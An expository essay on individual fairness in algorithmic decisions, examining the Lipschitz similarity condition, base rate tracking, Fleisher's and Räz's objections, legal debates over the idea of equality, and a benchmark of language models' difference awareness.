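Eva replies that the Lipschitz condition's success in these cases means little while nobody can supply the metric. He adds that a swap within S isn't necessarily unfair to S as a group, and that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect it if a lender swapped many people's scores. But a single swap would barely affect them. If S has 1,000 members and 500 of them would repay, giving one of the 500 a score of 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises the average score of those 500 by only 0.0016. The person with the wrong score still has a serious complaint, of the kind that individual fairness was meant to cover.

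Equalised odds requires groups to have the same average score among people who go on to reoffend, and also among people who don't. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that an algorithm can satisfy both this criterion and base rate tracking only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

The conflict comes entirely from the second half of Eva's rule. Suppose the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and in both groups the average score is 0.8 for people who reoffend and 0.2 for people who don't. The groups' average scores are then 0.56 and 0.44, a difference of 0.12, while the base rates differ by 0.2. The first half of the rule holds, as it always does under equalised odds, but the second fails. Eva could therefore combine equal error rates with the first half, which resembles the Lipschitz condition,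 but not with the whole rule.

Base rate tracking also allows scores to be wrong by the same amount for everyone. In an example from Stewart and colleagues, two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and the algorithm gives everyone in the first group 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2. Both averages are 1/6 too high, so the scores satisfy the rule. They would fail a version that uses ratios instead of differences, because the first group's average is 1.25 times its base rate and the second group's is 1.5 times.

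Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, proves that if base rate tracking held for every possible way of dividing people into groups, the predictions would have to be perfect, provided that some people have the predicted trait and others don't. One such division makes each person a group of one, with a base rate of 1 if they reoffend and 0 if they don't. Every score must then be off by the same amount in the same direction. That amount must be zero, because if the scores were too high, people who reoffend would have scores above 1, and if they were too low, the others would have scores below 0.

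In practice, the rule can cover only some groups. Stewart notes that standard lists of protected groups often omit the division between rural and urban people, although bias against rural people would still matter. Whoever applies the rule must also choose which outcome to count, since the base rate of arrests can differ from that of crimes. Eva's rule still requires judgment about who is similar to whom, but choosing a few groups and one outcome is much less work than setting 499,500 distances, and the law already names many of the groups.

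In *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) discuss a related rule that Eva calls Spacing, under which a group's average score may differ from its base rate by at most some threshold t. They object that nobody has said how to choose t. If t is 0.1, the rule would allow an algorithm to give Black defendants a score of 0.1 if they won't reoffend and 1 if they will, and white defendants 0 and 0.9. Every score is within 0.1 of the truth, but every error disadvantages Black defendants or favours white ones.

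Base rate tracking is easy to apply to real systems. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies it to the COMPAS risk scores and finds that they depart significantly from the rule. COMPAS had passed two other common group tests, weak calibration and predictive parity, which both require a given prediction to be equally reliable across races.

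## Whether the condition defines fairness

Dwork and colleagues wrote that they "capture fairness" with the principle of similar treatment. If the Lipschitz condition defines fairness, every decision that violates it must be unfair and every decision that satisfies it must be fair. The objection from age limits already casts doubt on the first claim, and Fleisher argues against the second. He also argues that nobody can apply the condition without already knowing what is fair, and that the metric it needs can't exist for many tasks.

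### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher begins with a counterexample, Universal Rejection, in which an admissions system rejects every applicant. The system treats all applicants identically, so it treats similar applicants similarly. If fairness were only similar treatment, the system couldn't be unfair. Yet an applicant who would have done well at college can rightly complain of unfairness, so fairness must involve more than similar treatment.

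Fleisher's second example, High Risk, suggests that the problem isn't limited to classifiers that treat everyone the same. A system scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and satisfies the condition. Its designers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. If two defendants had scores of 0.1 and 0.3 and the designers add 0.4, the new scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The difference is still 0.2, so the condition still holds. It also holds if some people reach the maximum score of 1, because a cap can't move scores further apart. The system still separates safer defendants from riskier ones, but a judge who detains anyone above 0.4 will now detain both defendants.

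A defender of the condition can reply that these decisions are wrong but not unfair. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, give a reason for this distinction. If a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar university, this may show only that the first one made a mistake. The charge of unfairness is more convincing if the applicant can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Ben-David and colleagues therefore require any measure of fairness to be comparative. If there is only one kind of person to judge, the measure must count the decision as fair, however bad it is.

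In *The Substance of Equality*, Waldron (1991) repeats William Frankena's case of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler commits an injustice, but he treats nobody unequally. On the comparative view, Universal Rejection is also wrong without treating anyone unequally.

Fleisher anticipates this kind of reply and gives several answers. John Rawls influentially identified justice with fairness, so the two may be hard to separate. On many accounts, fairness also requires a decision maker to be able to justify a decision to the person it affects, which neither system's designers could do. And if a rejected applicant called Universal Rejection unfair, we wouldn't correct their choice of word. Finally, a definition that counted such decisions as fair would do little to help make automated decisions ethical. This last answer concerns the definition's usefulness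 rather than its truth, and Ben-David and colleagues could accept it, since they say they use "fairness" in a narrow sense and that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient.

Some of the unfairness in High Risk may be comparative. A defendant who scores 0.5 today may have the same record as someone who scored 0.1 last week, before the change. If V, the set of people to compare, includes both, the system violates the condition by 0.4. The condition misses the problem only if V is limited to defendants scored after the change. Universal Rejection is a cleaner test, because a college that has never admitted anyone has never treated two similar applicants differently.

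Ben-David and colleagues themselves illustrate an awkward consequence of the comparative view. Suppose ten applicants are equally suitable and a college admits one of them. The other nine can all complain of unfairness. The college can satisfy all nine complaints by rejecting the admitted applicant too. This makes one person worse off and nobody better off, but the decision now counts as fair. A lottery would be a better solution, since giving each applicant a chance of 0.1 satisfies the condition and still fills the place. But someone who thinks fairness is purely comparative has to say that rejecting all ten is fairer than admitting one, and that fairness is sometimes not worth the harm it does.

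Even if fairness is purely comparative, the condition covers only part of it. Aristotle said that quarrels also start when unequals get equal shares. A gifted applicant can make the comparative complaint that Universal Rejection treated them exactly like someone who couldn't do the coursework. The condition also doesn't specify which of two people is the victim when the gap between their chances is too large. Ben-David and colleagues think that a meaningful definition of individual fairness must identify who was mistreated.

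### Harming one group while keeping the condition

Universal Rejection harms everyone, so it needn't discriminate against any group. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that a decision maker can also satisfy the condition while harming one group more than another. Räz uses "gerrymandering" to mean changing a classifier so that it still satisfies one measure of fairness but does worse on another.

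Suppose each applicant's score is their chance of admission, and the distance d between two applicants is the difference between their original scores. Half of group S score 0.5 and half score 0.6. In group T, three quarters score 0.4 and a quarter score 1. The scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition because any two applicants' chances differ by exactly d, and they satisfy statistical parity because both groups average 0.55.

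The college could now collapse the scores between 0.5 and 0.6 by lowering them all to 0.5, and take 0.1 off every higher score. Or it could use what Räz calls a folding map, which reverses the order of the scores between two points t and t′:

- φ(x) = x, if x is below t;
- φ(x) = 2t − x, if x is between t and t′;
- φ(x) = x − 2(t′ − t), if x is above t′.

With t at 0.5 and t′ at 0.6, the results are:

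| | Original | Collapsed | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, weaker half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S, stronger half | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| T, weaker three quarters | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T, stronger quarter | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average for S | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average for T | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.50 |

Both changes preserve the Lipschitz condition. The folding map has no jumps and rises or falls by exactly one unit for each unit of x, so it can't move two scores further apart. But the stronger half of S now have a worse chance than the weaker half, and no better a chance than the weakest applicants in T. This resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues raised as an objection to statistical parity. The condition still limits the damage within each pair, since an applicant who was 0.1 ahead of another can end up at most 0.1 behind.

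Räz proves that both changes lower the average for S by at least as much as the average for T if S is at least as common as T at every score in the interval and equal shares of both groups score above the interval. These assumptions aren't necessary, and the example doesn't meet the second. Folding also creates twice as large a gap between the groups as collapsing does (0.05 versus 0.025 in the example).

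A hostile college can't always do this. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, any change to the scores affects both groups equally. The changes also make the scores less accurate and harm some members of T, which the college may not want. But a collapse can happen without hostility, for example when a designer rescales scores or sorts them into risk bands. It is harder to detect than a fold because no applicant overtakes another.

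Räz concludes from these cases that where order matters, a fairness rule should protect it as well as distances. That would forbid the fold but not the collapse, which only creates ties. The merit rule of Joseph and colleagues also allows the collapse. Räz also recommends adding group criteria. In the example, a check for statistical parity would catch both changes.

An earlier version of the paper, Räz (2022), included a more ambitious proposal called "Leibniz fairness". Someone decides the exact chance of each outcome for everyone on a finite list, taking into account each person's features, merit and group. This leaves nothing to manipulate. Räz compares it to the one-time pad, a code that nobody can break but that is rarely practical. Adding a person to the list means starting again, because the newcomer may change what the others should get. Räz intends Leibniz fairness as an ideal for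 practical rules to approximate. It can't define fairness, though, because whoever draws up the list must already know what is fair.

### Two uses of race

Fleisher thinks the Lipschitz condition can't define fairness without being circular. A similarity metric has to count some differences between people and ignore others, and building the right one requires judgments about which differences it is fair to count. The condition depends on those judgments because it forbids nothing without a metric.

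He illustrates this with two universities that both want students who will succeed. In Discriminatory Admissions, a system trained on past decisions that favoured white applicants admits them at higher rates than Black applicants with the same records. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market makes Black students less likely to succeed. In Affirmative Action, the university adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation. It treats a Black applicant with a score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with a score of 1400.

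Suppose a difference of 500 points counts as a distance of 1. The second university adds 150 points to Black applicants' scores before it measures distances, and the first in effect subtracts 150.

| Pair of applicants | Distance, Discriminatory Admissions | Distance, Affirmative Action |
|---|---|---|
| White 1400, Black 1400 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| White 1400, Black 1250 | 0.6 | 0 |
| White 1250, Black 1400 | 0 | 0.6 |

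Each university can satisfy the condition under its own metric, and both metrics are sensitive to race. Both also give the first pair the same distance. Since distances are the same in both directions, the condition would let either university favour either applicant in that pair by up to 0.3. Fleisher thinks that even opponents of affirmative action should find the second case clearly better than the first. But distinguishing the two cases requires a moral judgment beyond the idea of similarity.

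Räz uses two extreme cases to show how little the condition itself requires. Suppose a university's records identify everyone uniquely, by fingerprints or DNA, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1. Every classifier then satisfies the condition under total variation. If the metric instead puts everyone at distance 0, only a classifier that treats everyone identically satisfies it. Between these extremes, the choice of metric also determines what the condition forbids.

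Dwork and colleagues proposed that society agree on the metric, but this doesn't answer Fleisher's point. People debating a metric are debating what is fair, and they can't settle that question by appealing to the condition.

### Is equality an empty idea?

Lawyers have argued over a more general version of this objection for decades. Peter Westen started the modern debate in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), which argues that the principle of treating like people alike has no content of its own. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the reasoning:

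1. "Alike" can't mean alike in every respect, because no two people are, and the principle would never apply.
2. It can't mean alike in some respect, because any two people are, and the principle would require treating everyone the same.
3. So it must mean alike in the respects that matter morally.
4. Deciding which respects matter means adopting a rule about how to treat people with certain features.
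5. Anyone who follows that rule will treat like people alike automatically, so the principle adds nothing.

Westen concluded that equality should be "banished from moral and legal discourse" as an explanatory norm. For example, a citizen whom the police stop from demonstrating can appeal to the right to demonstrate rather than to equality. Waldron observes that if the police break up Black demonstrators' marches but leave white marches alone, the Black demonstrators wouldn't be satisfied if the police banned both.

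*In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky, 1983) replies that Westen shows only that equality is insufficient by itself, not that it is meaningless. In Chemerinsky's view, equality is necessary because no other concept implies that it matters when people are treated differently. This defends the principle against the charge that it is useless, but a principle that is insufficient by itself isn't a definition of fairness.

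Burton replies that rules are empty in the same sense. The United States Constitution protects "freedom of speech", but it doesn't specify whether hanging the Governor in effigy is speech. A court has to decide whether that act is more like criticising the Governor in public or more like actually hanging the Governor. Judges therefore have to compare cases before they can apply the rule. If we gave up equality because it depends on outside judgments, we would have to give up rules as well, and legal reasoning would be impossible.

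This reply also supports individual fairness. In Ilvento's method for learning a metric, the arbiter compares people without stating a rule, much as Burton's judges compare cases. So people may recognise relevant similarities before they have any theory of fairness. But those comparisons are still moral judgments, and Fleisher's argument depends only on their coming before the metric.

Waldron accepts much of Westen's analysis but denies that equality always comes last in the reasoning. Suppose someone proposes giving graduates two votes each because they understand public affairs better. An intelligence test would show large differences among voters, while a cruder test of whether someone can reason at all would rate nearly all adults equal. The appropriate measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. Waldron argues that in debates about such principles we often have to fall back on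 the idea that people have equal worth. In individual fairness, equal worth could be a reason to set the distance between any two adults to 0 for voting. Equality would then help determine the metric, but as a moral premise that the Lipschitz condition doesn't contain.

Westen's fifth step also doesn't apply to the Lipschitz condition. A rule such as "every citizen may demonstrate" determines what each person gets, so comparing people afterwards adds nothing. A metric determines only how far apart people are, not what any of them should get. The condition has no content without a metric, but it adds something the metric alone doesn't provide, which is a limit on how differently people may be treated.

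It adds something close to a principle that Christopher Peters, another legal scholar, has examined and rejected. Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the usual principle is a tautology, since it amounts to the claim that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But he identifies a non-tautological version, in which the bare fact that one person got something is a reason to give it to another in the same situation. *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality* (Peters, 2000) illustrates this version with two children, Emily and Andy. Their parent lets Emily have chocolate cake and then decides that this was a mistake, because cake is bad for her. The question is whether Emily's cake is any reason to give some to Andy.

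Peters thinks one child's being given some food can be a reason to give the other child the same, but only because of the consequences, such as keeping peace at the table. If neither child could ever find out what the other had eaten, he thinks no reason would remain, though he suspects many people would still feel there was one. Kent Greenawalt, whom he quotes, replies that someone who does worse than an equal often feels wronged regardless of the consequences.

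The Lipschitz condition requires that Andy and Emily have the same chance of cake if they are at distance 0, whether or not either of them should have any. The parent would violate it by refusing Andy to avoid a second mistake. Someone who agrees with Peters will therefore think that the condition sometimes forbids a decision that wrongs nobody, while someone who agrees with Greenawalt will think that refusing Andy is a real, though perhaps minor, unfairness.

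### Collecting judgments people have already made

Fleisher considers a more modest defence, on which judgments about fairness come before the metric. The metric collects these judgments in one place, and the condition can then be used to find decisions that conflict with them, which is useful because there are so many pairs of applicants to check. If a panel has set the distance between applicants a and b at 0.05, and the distance between b and c at 0.05, the triangle inequality limits the distance between a and c to 0.1, even though nobody has compared them. A system that gives a and c chances differing by 0.2 is therefore wrong by the panel's own standards.

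Fleisher finds this defence promising, but thinks it gives the condition a role other than defining fairness. Even if the condition fits our considered judgments so well that we are justified in believing it, he argues, that doesn't make it a definition, because most of our justified beliefs aren't definitions of anything. A principle that fairness always requires may also be uninformative. Being born on Earth, for example, has so far been necessary for admission to college, but it tells us very little about who will get in.

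The defence also works only if people's judgments fit together into a metric, and Fleisher's last argument is that for many tasks they can't.

### Bridget, Claire and twenty points

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure, and so no definite rate at which to trade one for the other. Aristotle denied that all goods are comparable with one another. Modern philosophers often test for incommensurability by slightly improving one of the options. In Fleisher's first example, Adele can't decide between working for a charity and becoming a professor. Someone offers her twenty dollars to take the professorship. If the two jobs were equally good, the money should settle the matter, but she could reasonably remain undecided.

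The admissions case works the same way. Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and a test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both community and intellectual achievement, and can't decide between the two applicants. It then learns that Claire retook the test and scored 1320, but still can't decide.

Fleisher adds an ideal applicant, Alice, and measures everyone's distance from her. Writing Claire+ for Claire with the higher score, the argument is:

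1. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, so d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire).
2. It can't choose between Bridget and Claire+ either, so d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire+).
3. Claire+ is clearly a better applicant than Claire, so d(Alice, Claire+) < d(Alice, Claire).

The first two lines imply that Claire and Claire+ are equally far from Alice, which contradicts the third. No distances satisfy all three, so Fleisher concludes that no similarity metric is possible for this task.

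The first two lines are the weak point, because they infer that the applicants are equally distant from the ideal from the fact that the committee can't choose between them. In the example, though, being unable to choose doesn't make two applicants equally good. Fleisher could answer that the inference follows from using a metric, because if neither of two distances is smaller, they must be equal. But it follows only if an applicant is better exactly when she is closer to Alice, and the contradiction shows that no metric can have that property for this committee.

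Individual fairness doesn't need a metric with that property, because d measures how alike two people are, not how good they are. Suppose the college assigns 0.15 to a difference in volunteering, 0.15 to a difference in science prizes, and 0.04 to every 20 points on the test, and adds these up. Bridget and Claire are then 0.30 apart, Claire and Claire+ are 0.04 apart, and Bridget and Claire+ are 0.34 apart. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and the committee can satisfy the condition by giving all three a chance of 0.5. If Alice has both achievements and a score of 1600, Claire+ is 0.71 from her and Bridget is 0.75 from her, but the condition doesn't require the committee to prefer Claire+ for being closer to Alice.

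Fleisher could make a better argument. The college still had to decide that a difference in volunteering matters as much as 75 points on the test, which sets an exchange rate between values. The panel may be unable to say whether Bridget and Claire are further apart than two applicants who differ only by 150 points, and still be unable to say when the difference is 170 points. In that case, similarity itself fails the test of small improvements, and no single number for d(Bridget, Claire) is correct.

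This version of the argument is a weaker objection because the college can safely underestimate a distance, as Ilvento's method does. If every value from 0.2 to 0.4 is defensible, the college can use 0.2. But if the panel can't rule out any value between 0 and 1, the college would have to use 0 and treat the two applicants identically, which makes the remedy much less attractive.

Fleisher adds that group criteria avoid the problem, because they require only that we assign people to groups correctly. This is true of statistical parity but not of equal error rates, which require someone to weigh community against scholarship before deciding which applicants are capable.

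### Ranking people only where a ranking exists

Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ordering, a ranking that may leave some people unranked against each other. But he says a ranking doesn't show how far apart people are, and he thinks it would have to treat Bridget, Claire and Claire+ as tied, even though Claire+ is better than Claire.

The second difficulty isn't serious, since being unranked is different from being tied. A partial ordering can place Claire+ above Claire and leave Bridget unranked against both. Ben-David and colleagues note that the merit rule works with such an ordering. Under the rule, Claire+ must then have at least as good a chance as Claire.

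The first difficulty is serious because, if Bridget is unranked against the others, the merit rule places no limit on how the college treats her. It could admit Claire with certainty and give Bridget no chance. Even a rough metric protects Bridget better. A college could use both a cautious metric, to limit gaps in how people are treated, and a partial ordering, to determine who may not fall behind whom. This combination would also rule out the fold in Räz's example, which reversed two groups of applicants whose order was clear, but it would still allow Universal Rejection.

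### A poor definition but a useful test

Universal Rejection, High Risk and the folding map all count against using the condition as a definition of fairness. They also count against using it as the only check, since a college that did so would miss these problems. They aren't reasons to drop the condition, because a college without it could still reject everyone. The circularity argument counts only against the definition. A bank can still check its loans against a metric that it has good moral reasons to accept, even though those reasons come from outside the condition.

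Of the three arguments, only incommensurability could rule out using the condition at all, and Fleisher applies it only to tasks where the relevant values conflict in this way. Even for those tasks, it rules out a uniquely correct metric but still allows a cautious one. The case against using the condition is stronger for decisions that need a sharp cutoff, such as the minimum driving age.

Fleisher concludes that violations of the condition are evidence of unfairness. Satisfying it is evidence of fairness, but other findings, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can outweigh that evidence. Dwork and colleagues treated combining the condition with statistical parity as a second-best option for difficult cases, but Fleisher thinks using the two kinds of measure together should be standard practice.

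Ben-David and colleagues point out that two people are enough to prove a violation of the condition, and that the proof holds whoever else applies. By contrast, a finding about group parity can change when one more person applies. If a college admits 10 of 100 applicants from each group and then rejects a 201st applicant, the rejection breaks exact parity, even though the decisions on the first 200 haven't changed. To prove a violation of the condition, however, a rejected applicant would have to see the other person's file and know the college's metric.

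## Whether differences between people count only through the task

Even if everyone accepted a college's metric and the college never violated it, the Lipschitz condition might still seem to undervalue the ways in which people differ. This criticism is an argument from the definition itself:

1. Facts about people enter the condition D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) only through the similarity metric d.
2. The metric measures only differences that matter for the task.
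3. Other differences therefore have no effect. Two people who differ only in those ways are at distance 0 and must have the same chances.
4. A difference that does matter makes d larger. This permits a decision maker to treat the two people differently but never requires it.
5. The condition therefore protects human diversity only as far as the task gives a reason to, and not for what people are in themselves.

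Suppose a touring musician and an office clerk apply for a loan with identical bank records. The metric does not include their jobs, so they are at distance 0 and the bank must give them the same chance of a loan. The bank then finds that touring musicians miss slightly more payments, and the regulator agrees to put the two applicants 0.1 apart. The bank may now give the musician a chance up to 0.1 lower than the clerk's, even though nothing about this musician or the value of music has changed.

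The fourth step means that a relevant difference can take away people's protection but can't entitle them to anything. In the earlier loan example, the borrowers with lower credit were so far from everyone else that a lender could send them a hostile advertisement, and their difficulties gave it no duty to help them.

The first step holds for the fairness condition but not for the rest of Dwork and colleagues' linear program. The program also has a loss function, which can depend on anything about a person, so a college that values music can count admitting a violinist as a gain. But the loss function reflects what the college wants, not what it owes the violinist, and it can't give two people at distance 0 different chances of admission.

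The second step is easier to dispute. A regulator could refuse to let the bank count the musician's job, however well it predicts repayment, because banks shouldn't penalise people for how they live. Binns suggests that the idea of task relevance already includes such moral judgments, and Fleisher argues that it has to. The metric d can therefore protect the musician, but the regulator's reason is respect for how people live, which doesn't come from the task of lending. The criticism therefore works against anyone who thinks the task alone determines which differences count, but is weaker against someone who builds other values into d.

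### Ignoring a difference can be a form of respect

The musician was better off when the bank ignored the band, and people whose religion, sexuality or politics a lender might dislike also benefit when the lender ignores those differences. A distance of 0 lets people keep such differences without being treated worse for them. This counts against the third step, which treats ignoring a difference as a fault.

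In *Beyond bias and discrimination*, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) describe Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", a philosophical defence of ignoring differences. On this view, we respect people as moral equals by treating them as opaque, without assessing their personal merits and faults. A bank can't treat borrowers as completely opaque, because it has to look at their debts, but a good metric keeps it from considering much else.

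Giovanola and Tiribelli think fairness also requires respect for people as *particular individuals*. Writing about healthcare algorithms, they say researchers mostly equate fairness with the absence of bias. They cite Dwork and colleagues as an example of techniques against discrimination. They don't discuss the Lipschitz condition, but their argument supports the criticism. They draw on the philosopher Robert Noggle, who argues that a person is more than an instance of rational agency. Each person has a particular life and psychology, with their own attachments, goals and commitments, and respecting the person includes respecting these.

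Giovanola and Tiribelli give the example of an elderly person applying to a health programme that accepts only online applications. She may or may not need help with the form. A system that ignores her age may leave her without help, while classing every elderly person as vulnerable may insult her. Giovanola and Tiribelli want algorithms to use features such as age, sex and race to decide who might need extra support, but to give that support if the person explicitly asks for it. They also want patients to know which group the system has put them in and why, so they can correct it. They base this on a "right to justification", under which everyone may demand reasons for how others treat them. A companion paper, *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), includes "fair equality of relationship" among the components of fairness and bases it on the same respect for particular individuals.

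Suppose two elderly applicants have identical records, but only one wants help. They are at distance 0, so the Lipschitz condition requires the programme to give them the same chance of help. The programme can satisfy the condition and still respect the difference by making both the same offer, which each may accept or refuse. It can also record who asked for help and treat that as a relevant difference. Giovanola and Tiribelli's proposal is therefore compatible with the condition, but the condition does not require the programme to ask applicants whether they want help.

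To ask for help, people must reveal something about themselves, and those who are ashamed or don't know that help exists may not ask. Giovanola and Tiribelli would also let the system offer support when it "properly" recognises a need. This would reach some of the people who don't ask, but it brings back the risk of misjudging the applicant who is managing well.

### A test that one applicant can't read

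Disability makes the criticism harder to answer. Suppose Hugo and Iris are equally good at mathematics, but Iris is blind and the college's test is on paper. Hugo scores 75 and Iris scores 5. Under the earlier metric, which divides the difference in scores by 20 and caps the result at 1, they are as far apart as possible, which allows the college to reject her.

Iris needs a test in Braille rather than extra points. Extra points may be reasonable for someone who took an exam in a second language, because their score still reflects much of what they know. Iris's score contains almost no information about her mathematics, so the college can't work out how many points to add.

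The college can apply the condition to the choice of test. Whether it then allows her a Braille test depends on how the college defines the metric and the outcomes:

| Metric compares | Possible outcomes | Print for Hugo, Braille for Iris | Print for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | Print or Braille | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ability and how people read | Print or Braille | Allowed | Allowed |
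| Ability only | A test the person can read, or one they can't | Allowed | Forbidden |

In the first row, Hugo and Iris are at distance 0, so they must have the same chance of each format. This rules out the one arrangement that would let both of them show what they can do. The second row fits the fourth step of the criticism, because recognising Iris's blindness allows the college to help her but does not require it to.

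The third row is the best reply to the criticism. If the college describes outcomes by their effect on each person, equal treatment requires different papers, so a difference between people creates a duty. But Dwork and colleagues' definition takes the set of outcomes as given and has no rule for describing them. The third row also permits the college to give Hugo the Braille paper and Iris the printed one, because both would then be equally unable to read the test.

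The task supports Iris's claim too, because the college wants to measure ability and can't do so with a paper she can't read. The task gives no such support to claims about religious dress. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. American civil rights law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the store can forbid a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab.

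Suppose the two applicants are equally good at selling clothes, so they are at distance 0 for that task. Banning both the cap and the hijab satisfies the condition because it treats the applicants identically, while allowing only the hijab violates it. The store could redescribe the outcome as being able to work there without giving up a religious practice, and the exception would then satisfy the condition. But the task of selling clothes gives no reason to choose that description. The criticism is strongest in this case because the law protects the hijab for its place in the wearer's life.

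### When identical treatment is the mistake

The headwear question is one of 16,000 that Wang and colleagues wrote to test whether language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, recognise when a difference between groups should matter. They call this ability difference awareness. One failure they cite is that Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis.

They first reviewed 37 existing sets of fairness tests for language models. A model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups the same. Only three required a model to distinguish between groups and also clearly specified what the right answer depended on.

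Their own questions form eight sets of 2,000. Four sets are about facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum from a given country or which groups are over-represented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. In each set, answering correctly requires distinguishing between two groups in 1,000 questions and treating them the same in the other 1,000.

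Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions where the groups should be distinguished that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. Suppose a model correctly picks a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where a difference matters, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 questions where no difference matters. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Guessing gives about a third on both.

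The researchers tested ten models from five families between September and December 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but no higher on difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was larger on questions about values, but it also occurred on questions about facts. After the instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Asylum questions were the exception. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models then also distinguished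 between groups when they shouldn't.

These scores are for models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced, and multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves in conversation. Some sets also cover few situations. The legal questions that call for different treatment come from 66 situations, each worded in about 15 ways. People can also reject the values behind some of the answers. Wang and colleagues advise choosing the sets that suit the user's purpose instead of averaging all eight.

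The experiment does show that treating everyone identically can be a mistake, even when it scores well on ordinary fairness tests. Aristotle described the same mistake when he complained about unequals getting equal shares, and the Lipschitz condition permits it. But difference awareness concerns groups, so a model could answer every question correctly and still assume that a particular Muslim woman wears a hijab, or that a particular elderly patient needs help with a form.

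### Judging each case on its own

Binns argues that individual fairness conflicts with individual justice, the idea that each person should be judged on their own case and not by generalising from people who share their features. The two have similar names, and people who distrust comparisons between groups may confuse them.

Binns traces individual justice to another remark of Aristotle's, that about some things "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms". The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom Binns follows here, calls the idea individualised or particularised justice. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. It is one reason to let officials use discretion and to keep a person involved in automated decisions, since that person can consider circumstances the algorithm doesn't record.

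Suppose two applicants have identical files, including a sharp fall in grades in their last year. One spent that year nursing her dying father, and the other lost interest in school. The files record neither fact, so the applicants are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of acceptance. On Binns's account, a similarity metric represents people only by their recorded features, and everyone with the same features gets the same result. Individual fairness is then a kind of group fairness with very small groups.

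The college could add a question about caring for relatives. The metric would then separate the two applicants, but it would also treat the first as similar to other carers, whose circumstances may have been quite different. More features make the comparisons finer, but they are still generalisations, because the college chooses the features and their weights before it meets the applicant. Treating everyone as unique doesn't help either, because the condition then forbids nothing, as in Räz's fingerprint example.

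A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes predictions based only on a person's own history from those based on similar people, and argues that most machine learning makes the second kind. A bank might come close to using only a person's own history for a customer of twenty years, but a college can't because its applicants haven't studied there before.

Discretion has its own problems. The former jurors in the survey described earlier differed widely in how often they granted bail to defendants they rated the same. Some of this variation may reflect attention to particular cases, but a defendant has good reason to fear that it mostly reflects who is judging. Interviewers also generalise, since they rely on what they know about other people to decide whether a story about a dying father is sincere, or whether it explains the grades.

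It is also unclear what individual justice adds once somebody gives a reason. Suppose an admissions officer excuses the carer's grades because the carer was nursing a parent. If the officer would do the same for anyone else in those circumstances, the decision follows a general rule that the college hadn't yet written down, and the metric can include it next year. If the officer wouldn't, the next carer can complain of being treated differently from a similar applicant, which violates individual fairness. The defensible part of individual justice may therefore be a duty to keep looking for relevant facts that the file omits.

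That duty can also mean not using an algorithm. *FanFAIR*, a paper about assessing data sets for fairness, links fairness to flexible judgment where a rule is too general or doesn't apply. In its example, a doctor might fairly decline to use a diagnostic model for a patient whose characteristics are rare in its training data, even if the model is accurate for most people.

### Three candidates and three employers

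People's own preferences are another difference that the Lipschitz condition ignores. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, give the example of a university careers fair for software developers. Three candidates, i, j and k, have similar grades, so they are at distance 0 or close to it. The university can give each of them one interview, with employer X, Y or Z. Their preferences differ, perhaps because of where they want to live or how much they want to work:

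- i prefers X, then Y, then Z;
- j prefers Y, then Z, then X;
- k prefers Z, then X, then Y.

The university could give each candidate their first choice, but doing so would violate the Lipschitz condition. The candidates are alike for the task, so they must have similar chances of each interview. To measure their loss, suppose a first choice is worth 1 to a candidate, a second choice ½ and a third choice 0.

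| Arrangement | i | j | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviews with X | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1½ |
| Each has an equal chance of X, Y and Z | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| Everyone gets their first choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The equal lottery leaves all three worse off on average than their first choices would. Sending everyone to X does not harm i, but it harms j and k. Kim and colleagues warn that a decision maker who must treat everyone alike may choose the outcome that the majority prefers, harming a minority the condition is meant to protect.

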